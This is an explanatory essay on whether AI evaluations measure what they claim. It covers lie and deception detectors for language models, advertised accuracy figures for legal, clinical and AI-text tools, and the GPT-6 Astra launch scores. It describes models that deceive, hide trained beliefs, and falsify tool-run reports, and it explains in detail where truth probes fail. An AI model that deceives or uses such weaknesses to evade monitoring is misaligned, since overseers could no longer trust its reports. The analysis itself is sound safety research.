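Ren and colleagues define lying as contradicting one's belief with the intent that someone accept the statement as true, but their procedure checks only for the contradiction. They say that intent is "built into the fabric of the examples". When they labeled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated judge's 86.4% of the time. This is evidence that the judge usually extracted the right position, but not that the models meant to mislead anyone. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether what it had said was true, and its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. This doesn't establish intent either, because a model that was only playing a role would also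 say afterwards that its statements were untrue.

In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the president asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a thriller-style scene that described the agent's posture and expression. MASK would label this answer dishonest because it contradicts facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in this situation, and a novelist who wrote the same scene wouldn't be deceiving the reader.

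To test this, they asked several Google models whether MASK's system prompts looked like ones they would encounter in real use. All except Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real users. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who would write such a prompt. It very often guessed an AI researcher or engineer for MASK, but seldom did so for the control set.

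These results make role-play a serious possibility, but they don't establish it. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, a model may not consider whether a scenario is real until someone asks. A model can also recognize a test without playing a part, just as a job applicant can know that an integrity questionnaire is a test and still lie on it.

MASK can also miss deception. In another scenario, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know of any rodents in the building. MASK counted the model's answer as honest because the model admitted that they did, but the model also made up reassuring details, including a professional pest-control service. Smith and colleagues think that such errors matter less when MASK is used to compare models, as it was designed to do, because large differences should still show.

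That holds only if the errors affect all models about equally. If larger models are more likely to treat the scenarios as fiction, they may also play along more often. This could explain part of Ren and colleagues' finding that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60).

A model's own explanation can suggest that an answer labeled deceptive was not meant to deceive. In an early version of another dataset, the model received questions about dangerous biology, along with a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon and an instruction to reply with a single letter. A wrong answer counted as deception if the model otherwise knew the right one. Gemma 3 27B often gave a letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted the user to believe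 the wrong answer. It may have been trying to refuse while still following the instruction to give a letter, though Smith and colleagues note that it may also have been trying to deceive, but badly.

### A lie or a changed belief

MASK and similar tests assume that a model that expresses a belief in one context still holds it in another. Smith and colleagues tested this by telling Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. An evaluator who knows that Gemini normally gives its real name would label "I am Qwen" a lie.

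They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity. But after MASK scenarios, it almost always identified itself as Google's model when they told it to stop role-playing and asked it about itself. The same request also got Gemini to drop the Qwen identity when the system prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". They conclude that the plain statement probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

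The contrast between "You are" and "Pretend you are" is good evidence that small changes in wording matter. But a model intent on keeping up a lie would also give consistent answers. Smith and colleagues recognize this problem, noting that questioning a model is a good way to find out what it believes, except when it may be lying.

### Detecting false statements

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. The simplest is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues argue that a method that detects all of them would also detect all strategic deception. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believed and decide whether fiction counts as false.

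Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, disputes the claim that detecting lies would catch all deception, because people can deceive by saying true things. When a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston in a US court hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he replied that his company had had one. This was true, but it hid that he had also had personal accounts. A direct follow-up question might have forced him to lie or confess, and Smith and colleagues suggest asking models such follow-up questions.

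Berger trained probes on three small models to distinguish true statements from false ones, then tested them on answers to 97 questions. Given only the answers, the probes flagged 79% to 84% of the lies, 47% to 57% of the misleading true statements and 18% to 28% of the honest answers. When Berger included the questions in both training and testing, the probes flagged 64% to 83% of the misleading statements, and the difference in flag rates between misleading statements and lies was significant for only one model.

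This blind spot therefore depends heavily on how researchers train the probe. But a probe that flags so many true statements is reacting to something besides falsehood, perhaps to answers that avoid the question. For example, the misleading answer about what a hippopotamus eats described the prey of African predators. Berger also supplied all the answers, so the test doesn't show whether the probes would detect a model's own attempts to deceive.

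### When a truth probe detects the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that truth probes can track something other than truth. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B's activations for true and false statements about animals, cities and other topics. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on new statements about science. On negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37% to 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Accuracy on the negated test statements rose to only 53% to 60% after the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies were added to the training data.

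They also tested a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, on the principle that exactly one of them should be true. If the probe gives the statement a probability of p and its negation a probability of q, training tries to minimize:

loss = (1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes the probe for being unsure. But a probe that only detects the word "not", giving every positive statement a 1 and every negated one a 0, has a loss of (1 − 1 − 0)² + 0² = 0, the lowest possible. The probe came close to this on the model's last layer, where it gave positive statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones an average of 0.035, and was right about 55% of the time. The method includes a step meant to hide the negation from the probe, but that step failed here.

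Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training data would probably produce better probes. Their broader argument, which doesn't depend on negation, is that researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and these also tend to be commonly believed and easy to verify. A probe that learned "true and commonly believed" would do just as well on such data as one that learned "true". The two would differ only on disputed or little-known statements, where people would most want a truth detector.

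### Written reasoning and specially trained models

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the response is easy to label as deceptive, and Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. But written reasoning is not always a faithful record, and this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it. A detector that scores well against these labels may therefore only be able to detect deception that the model writes about.

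Another approach is to train a model to have a known belief and lie about it. Smith and colleagues object that training a model to say false things doesn't establish what it believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, agree. In *Did you lie?*, they reviewed seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Asking the models isn't a reliable check either. According to the researchers' summary of the paper, the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of these models, falsely confessed to things like hidden goals on 17% to 27% of questions.

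Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to express a hidden belief or behavior in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. Some of these models assume that the user is a woman. They deny knowing the user's gender when asked directly, but use the feminine form "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. The translation is better evidence of a belief than a statement would be, because the task never mentions gender.

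Two probes and a method based on the probabilities of yes-or-no answers had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie. Balanced accuracy averages a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. On the 13 trained models, the three methods fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. An LLM judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

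Cooney and colleagues point out that this circularity is hard to avoid. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other tools.

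### Cases found in use

Researchers could also study models that take actions, since a model's actions can contradict what it says. If a coding agent sees a test fail and then reports that it passed, there is at least a record of what it saw. But Smith and colleagues warn that realistic cases have more possible explanations, such as a misunderstood instruction or a habit learned in training.

*AgentDecept* (2026) is a benchmark that puts tool-using agents under pressure. A probe detected the runs in which the benchmark labeled a Gemini agent as having falsified something, with an AUROC of 0.979. But the probe used activations from an observer model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of Gemini's run, so they can't show what Gemini intended.

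Despite its high AUROC, the probe caught only 18.9% of the falsified runs when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of neutral turns (single steps of a run). At that threshold, a neutral run of 20 turns would have about an 18% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99²⁰), if one flagged turn is enough to flag a run and false alarms are independent.

### From instructed lies to strategic ones

The last option is to train a detector on simple cases and hope it generalizes. The best-known attempt is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the researchers told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They trained a probe to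 predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. They excluded the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of the reply so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

The probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on quite different tests. In one, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an illegal tip and then answers its manager's questions about the trade. This transfer from a few simple facts is impressive, though Smith and colleagues note that the trading bot is also a role. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2% after they corrected it. The error shouldn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

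On the smaller Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe of this design averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. It scored 0.984 on one of them but only 0.374 on a part of MASK, where it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. In the Boeing scenario, it flagged a truthful answer. Training with other instructions, such as one about lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.797, but this figure uses the best probe for each dataset. A single probe they chose on separate data averaged 0.721.

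Natarajan and colleagues argue that these probes detect deceptive intent, because the choice of instruction explained 71% of the variation in performance and the choice of training facts only 2.5%. This shows that the instruction matters, but a probe that only recognized the type of instruction would give the same result.

Kumar (2026) ran a more direct test in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. Kumar instructed Gemma 3 models to answer questions falsely, but they gave the correct answer anyway in 29% to 41% of cases. Probes on two of the models had an AUROC of at least 0.998 whether or not the model had lied. As Kumar says, the probes could be detecting an intention to deceive that sometimes failed, or just the instruction to answer falsely.

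*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with the label "the model lied", if both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − h) + d]

Here h is how often the model lies under the honest instruction, and d is how often it lies under the deceptive one. If h is 0 and d is 65%, roughly as in Kumar's data, the labels agree 82.5% of the time. A probe that perfectly identified the instruction and detected nothing else would have an AUROC of 1.00 for the instruction but only about 0.87 for lying.

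Other tests make the innocent explanation more likely. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, applied Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes to sarcasm, games that allow only wrong answers, and translations of deceptive lines. The probes often flagged these, although nobody was being deceived. Kumar also found that a probe trained on falsehoods that the largest Gemma model was told to produce scored 1.00 on new examples of the same kind, 0.46 on role-play and 0.15 on MASK.

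Researchers who build probes reply that some of these failures come from narrow training data. Kumar's probes did badly on answers written in unfamiliar styles, but after training on four styles they averaged about 0.98 on four others. This is good evidence that probes can learn to ignore style, but it doesn't show whether they detect the instruction or the intent.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) deals with the instruction problem more directly. It keeps a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the same answer in ten out of ten neutral attempts. It then adds a hint that presses the model to switch, and samples up to 16 answers to find one that keeps to the original belief and one that abandons it. Both answers follow the same prompt, so a probe can't tell them apart by recognizing an instruction. It is still important to check whether the hint changed the model's belief, which would make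 the switched answer sincere. Some hints should also agree with the model's belief, because otherwise a rule that flags every answer that follows the hint would score perfectly.

Smith and colleagues argue that without trusted examples of strategic deception, nobody can check whether generalization has succeeded, though they don't claim that it will fail.

### What would justify the word "deception"

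Suppose a developer reports that its deception detector has an AUROC of 0.97, based on a test in which the model played honest and deceptive characters. A more accurate report would say: "The probe distinguished responses the model wrote when told to play a deceptive character from those it wrote when told to play an honest one, with an AUROC of 0.97 for this model and dataset. We did not test whether the model believed its statements were false or intended to mislead anyone." The report should also give the share of deceptive-character responses the probe caught at a low false-alarm rate.

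Stronger claims need more evidence about the examples:

| Claim | What the labels must establish |
|---|---|
| Detects instructions to deceive | Which instruction the model received |
| Detects false statements | Whether each statement was false |
| Detects lies | That the model believed the opposite when it made the statement |
| Detects strategic deception | That the model also said it to create a false belief in someone, in service of a goal |

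For the third claim, the best evidence is behavior that depends on the belief without mentioning it, like the French translations. For the fourth, researchers would also have to vary what the audience knows, as with the skeptical dog owner, and rule out role-play. The detector should flag these cases but not honest mistakes, fiction, or truthful answers to the same prompts. No single result would be conclusive, but a detector that passed all these tests would be much better supported than one that scored high on instructed lies.

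Borsboom's causal account of validity would also require differences in deceptive intent to cause the differences in the detector's scores. Levinstein and Herrmann similarly argue that an activation pattern counts as a model's belief only if the model uses it. Researchers can test this by altering the pattern and checking whether the model's behavior changes. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that success at detecting deception doesn't always go with success at controlling it, so a good detection score can't replace this test.

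Smith and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require labeling individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, and only one of them has the detector. If neither had it, each should win about half the time, so a higher win rate for the model with the detector would show that the detector is useful. The detector might still have learned a feature of the game, such as which roles usually lie, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with different games.

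A detector can also be useful without detecting deception itself. Cooney and colleagues note that a signal that merely correlates with lying, such as one for general misbehavior, could help auditors decide which transcripts to read. To support a claim that the detector helps auditors, a developer needs to show only that they find more problems when they use it.

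## Advertised accuracy: legal research tools, Pieces Technologies and Workado

Researchers usually publish some explanation of how they got a score, but advertisements often give only the score or a promise such as "hallucination-free". People may act on these claims, and US law requires advertisers to have evidence for them. Outsiders challenged such claims in three cases from 2024 and 2025. University researchers tested AI tools for lawyers, the Texas attorney general investigated a maker of hospital software, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged a company that sold a detector of AI-written text.

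### "Hallucination-free" legal research

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated the US market for legal databases. In late 2023 and early 2024, both released AI tools that answer legal questions in prose, with citations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, and one of its executives said its method reduced them "to nearly zero".

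In that method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the question. The model can then take the date of a case from a document instead of relying on its training data. The answer can still contain errors if the search returns the wrong documents or the model misreads the right ones.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to three of these tools and to GPT-4. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy concerned law that has changed or differs between courts, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

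The researchers preregistered their 202 questions by filing them publicly before running the test. This kept them from choosing questions they already knew the tools would fail. They had tried only one of the questions beforehand.

They judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was grounded. An answer is correct if it is accurate and relevant, and grounded if its key statements cite legal documents that support them. It counts as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source for a claim that the source doesn't support. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is still hallucinated if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, as support. Refusals and correct answers without citations count as incomplete.

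| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because most of its answers were incomplete. The last column, calculated from the others, is a better guide for a lawyer who has received a full answer.

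LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions. It had no documents to consult, and the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. This instruction probably made it guess more often, so the comparison may favor the legal tools. Even so, when the two Thomson Reuters tools did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

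With 202 questions, the 95% interval for Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate is about 12% to 23%, and for Westlaw's it is about 27% to 40%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Length explains some of it. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a longer answer has more room for a mistake. If every word carried the same risk of error, Lexis+ AI would have hallucinated in about 31% of its complete answers at Westlaw's length, which is still well below Westlaw's 44%.

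The tools also tended to fail in different ways. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's, while poor retrieval contributed to 20% of Westlaw's and 47% of Lexis+ AI's.

To check the labels, a fourth rater regraded 48 of the answers using only the written instructions, and agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77). This agreement is stronger evidence because the raters could read the cited cases. But the fourth rater disagreed on 7 of the 48 answers, or 14.6%, which is large compared with a hallucination rate of 17%. A stricter or more lenient rater could therefore have produced a noticeably different rate.

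This matters little for a promise of no hallucinations, because a few clear errors are enough to refute that promise. One such error was a Westlaw answer that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

### A real citation and a false answer

LexisNexis's promise covered linked citations, not answers. In one of the study's examples, Lexis+ AI wrote that a new Missouri law made it a crime to camp on state-owned land without permission, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The case is real and the link would lead to it, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck down the law in that case.

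Another user asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and Lexis+ AI supplied a real case decided by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues note that a tool could link *Brown v. Board of Education* to every answer and still meet the promise. They also mention a report that in 2024 Lexis+ AI cited cases from 2025, so the promise may have failed even in its narrow sense.

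Two Thomson Reuters executives used the word "hallucination" differently. One seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes or regulations, while the other defined hallucinations as plausible responses that are completely false. The narrower meaning excludes most of the errors in the study. Of ten Westlaw hallucinations that the researchers describe in detail, nine misstate real law or real cases, and one invents a legal provision.

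A guarantee that citations are real is still useful, since courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT made up. But a false answer with a real citation can be harder to catch, because the lawyer has to read the case to find the error.

Better citations can make a false answer harder to check. Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw's database flags as bad law. If so, the filter removes the bad citation but leaves the false statement. An honest version of the LexisNexis claim would be that every linked citation leads to a real legal document, but the document may not support the answer.

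### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used the wrong product. Ask Practical Law AI searches guides and checklists by the company's own lawyers, and the company said it was not meant for researching cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the executive's "nearly zero" remark had been about AI-Assisted Research.

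Both criticisms were fair. But the company had refused the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research three times, and it had marketed Practical Law as a source of accurate answers across all major practice areas. It gave them access after the first version of the preprint came out. Magesh and colleagues then ran the same questions on AI-Assisted Research and published the results in an updated preprint in June 2024. AI-Assisted Research gave accurate answers about twice as often as the Practical Law tool, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

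LexisNexis had meanwhile promoted the first version of the study. Its article *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses more than three times as often as the Thomson Reuters product. This was true of Ask Practical Law AI, which had a much smaller library to search. Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses about 1.5 times as often as AI-Assisted Research.

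Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, then wrote in a guest post for Thomson Reuters that the company's internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers had graded the answer to each of hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer had settled their disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study found more errors partly because it included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

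Both results could be right. Dahn's post doesn't define accuracy, and if an answer counts as inaccurate only when it contains an error, the comparable figure from the study is 67%, not 42%. Easier questions could account for some of the remaining gap, but probably not all of it, because hallucination rates were also high on general legal questions, the main use for these tools. The researchers published half of their questions, with the answers and labels, and kept the other half for future tests. Dahn's post includes no questions or error categories, so outsiders can't check the 90%.

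Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates don't estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use. They deliberately chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem. But Stanford's first headline, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *New Findings AI on Trial* (2024), was that legal models hallucinate in "1 out of 6 Queries". The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* now reads "1 out of 6 (or More) Benchmarking Queries", which correctly limits the result to the benchmark.

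In a later post, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) proposed replacing "hallucinations" with "errors" or "inaccuracies", because people often take "hallucinations" to mean only fabrication. This is good advice for advertisers too, because a company willing to call its citations "hallucination-free" would probably hesitate to call its answers "error-free".

The study describes products from the spring of 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study doesn't cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. The newer tools probably make fewer errors, since LLRX's other article describes fairly consistent improvement from one generation of models to the next. But we can't tell from the 2024 results how many fewer, and anyone who quotes the 17% or the 33% should name the product and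 the year.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same as 0.001%. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. Pieces had announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries.

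Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated Pieces Technologies' advertised hallucination rate and settled with the company in September 2024. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, an account by the law firm Kelley Drye, quotes a definition of hallucination as an output that is "incorrect or misleading". That definition could cover a wrong dose, an invented allergy, or a true statement that gives a false impression. The advertised rate covered only severe or critical cases, so its meaning depended on which hallucinations Pieces put in those categories.

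The meaning of the rate also depended on what Pieces counted, as with OpenAI's rates. If it was a share of summaries, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe hallucinations, but if it was a share of statements and each summary had 20, they could contain more than 1,000.

Such a low rate is hard to verify. Suppose reviewers check n summaries and find no severe hallucination. If the true rate is p, the chance of this happening is:

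(1 − p)ⁿ

If reviewers find no severe errors in n summaries, the 95% upper limit on the severe error rate is about 3/n, the rate at which they would have a 5% chance of finding none. A thousand summaries without a severe error would therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 333. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would need about 300,000 such summaries, which would take 25,000 hours to check at five minutes each.

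Software could do most of the checking, but then the result depends on how many severe errors the software misses. If it catches only half of them, the company needs about 600,000 clean summaries. Pieces had enough summaries for such a test, but a buyer would need to know whether the company had run one, and how.

The attorney general found the advertised rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that it may have violated the Texas law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement was an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which a company makes commitments without admitting that it broke the law. It therefore didn't establish the true rate, and it doesn't prove that the software made more errors than advertised.

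The agreement requires Pieces to disclose clearly what its accuracy figures mean. State AG Report adds that Pieces must also disclose how it calculates them and any known risk of error. Kelley Drye says Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its figures. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces said the attorney general could rescind it on request after one year.

Disclosure would help a hospital even if the rate was accurate. For example, a hospital that learned "severe" covered only errors likely to cause lasting harm would know it still had to watch for less harmful errors.

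### Workado's 98% detector

Workado, formerly Content at Scale, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Unlimited use cost $49 a month from September 2023 to August 2024.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in final form in August 2025, Workado had not built the detector. Students in Norway had developed the underlying model, RoBERTa-academic-detector, for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

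The students had also tested the model and published the results. The 98.3% came from academic text. On other kinds of text, the best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado used the academic result to advertise the tool to marketers and other writers, and did no tests of its own on the kind of text they would submit.

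This case avoids the difficulties of measuring deception or reasoning, because whoever builds the test set knows which texts came from ChatGPT and can label them reliably. The 98.3% score may well be right for research abstracts. The problem is external validity, because Workado applied the result to other kinds of writing and to AI systems whose output the students had not used in training.

FTC staff also confused two of the figures in an April 2025 press release. Citing the complaint, they wrote that accuracy on general-purpose content was "just 53 percent", but the complaint gives 53.2% as the recall and 74.5% as the accuracy. The commission's official summary, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), correctly applies the 53% only to AI-generated text.

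If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly passed about 96% of the human ones:

2 × 74.5% − 53.2% = 95.8%

According to the complaint, the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss" for a user who checks only AI-written marketing copy. That is fair for this user, who cares only about recall, but it would be misleading as a general description of the detector, because a coin toss would flag half of all human writing and this model would flag about 4%.

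That 4% could still do a lot of harm in a school. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written. The detector would catch about 53 of them and wrongly flag about 38 of the 900 human-written ones, so about two in five of the accused students would be innocent.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 21, 2025, it may make claims about how well its products detect AI-generated content only if the claims are not misleading and it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated this evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must be scientific where experts in the field would expect it to be.

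The order also lists the records that Workado must keep about any test it relies on:

- the test procedure and the reasons for choosing its metrics
- the test data, where they came from, and how many items were in each class
- how the preparation of the test data differed from that of the training data
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- why the test data suit the way customers are expected to use the product
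- the statistical analysis, including tables of correct and incorrect classifications

The fifth record would have addressed the fault in the 98.3% claim by requiring Workado to explain why research abstracts were a suitable test for marketing copy. The last record would have shown that the model missed nearly half of the AI-written texts outside academic writing.

The order, which the FTC approved after a period of public comment, runs for at least 20 years.

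### Substantiation and validity

In advertising law, substantiation is the evidence a company has for a claim when it makes the claim. The FTC charged that Workado's figure was false or misleading, or that the company lacked adequate evidence when it advertised the figure. Lack of evidence is a separate ground, so a company that invents an accuracy figure has made an unsubstantiated claim even if the figure later turns out to be right.

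Validity doesn't depend on what the company knew, or on who gathered the evidence and when. A claim can therefore be substantiated and still be wrong, for instance if a company tests carefully but later research finds a flaw in the method. Under its order, Workado could not simply keep repeating such a claim, because it needs adequate evidence each time it makes the claim and has to weigh that evidence against everything else that is known.

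The law also applies to what an advertisement implies. The Workado order covers claims made "expressly or by implication". By that standard, a promise of hallucination-free citations could be a problem if lawyers reasonably take it to mean that the answers are reliable, even when every citation is real. Magesh and colleagues warn that vendors who use "hallucination" without saying which mistakes they mean could face claims of false or misleading advertising. In covering implied claims, the legal test resembles Kane's approach to validity, which requires spelling out the whole argument from the score to the conclusion.

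The legal standard may be weaker in another respect, because the order measures evidence by "standards generally accepted in the relevant fields", and a field can accept poor methods. For example, many researchers labeled hallucinations by word overlap before others showed how often this method marked correct answers as hallucinations. A company that had advertised a detector based on such a test could have pointed to published papers that did the same. The order also requires methods that the profession accepts as accurate and reliable, but this excludes a flawed method only if the profession has noticed the flaw.

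The evidence for an accuracy claim also doesn't have to be public. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's detector. The second group also wanted Workado to publish the detector's effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined, saying the ban on unsupported claims and the requirement to keep evidence were enough.

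According to the FTC's summary, the proposed order would have required Workado to post a statement of its supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order still refers to a provision on this public statement but does not contain one. Workado must show its evidence to the FTC on request, but the order gives its customers no similar right.

The Texas agreement emphasizes disclosure to buyers more than the Workado order does. If Pieces chooses disclosure over an audit, a hospital learns what the rate means and how the company calculated it, but still has to trust that the company did the calculation properly. The Workado order requires good evidence, but customers have to trust that it exists. Before buying, a hospital or school can ask for the definition of the metric and for test results on records or essays like its own.

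## The launch claims for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in its launch post. One piece of evidence for its intelligence was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. The main evidence for its alignment was a test in which Astra went beyond the authorized target in 0% of cases, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48%.

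### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, tries actions, and has to work out what they do and how to win. According to the benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, the "semi-private" set.

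Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two people finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula in the official scoring program for each completed level:

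level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

In this formula, a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the human baseline, which is roughly the median for first-time players who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for that level. ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the baseline, when finishing would score only 4%. An unfinished level scores 0. Level 6 counts six times as much as level 1, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games.

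A model can get a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level. In a six-level game, a model that earned 1.15 on each of the first five levels could take 26% more actions than the baseline on the last one and still score 100%.

### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with two test setups. In the standard setup, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and must write down whatever it wants to remember. In the adapted setup, OpenAI's software preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort:

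| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI advertised the best of these 12 results. Choosing the best reasoning effort made little difference in the adapted setup, where even the lowest score was 96.7%. Forlini reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%. That was the result at maximum effort, and OpenAI seems to have replaced it with the slightly better result at high effort.

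The setup mattered much more than the reasoning level. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapted setup than it did with maximum reasoning in the standard one. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. A model that isn't reasoning should have little private reasoning to preserve, so compaction may be responsible for much of the gain.

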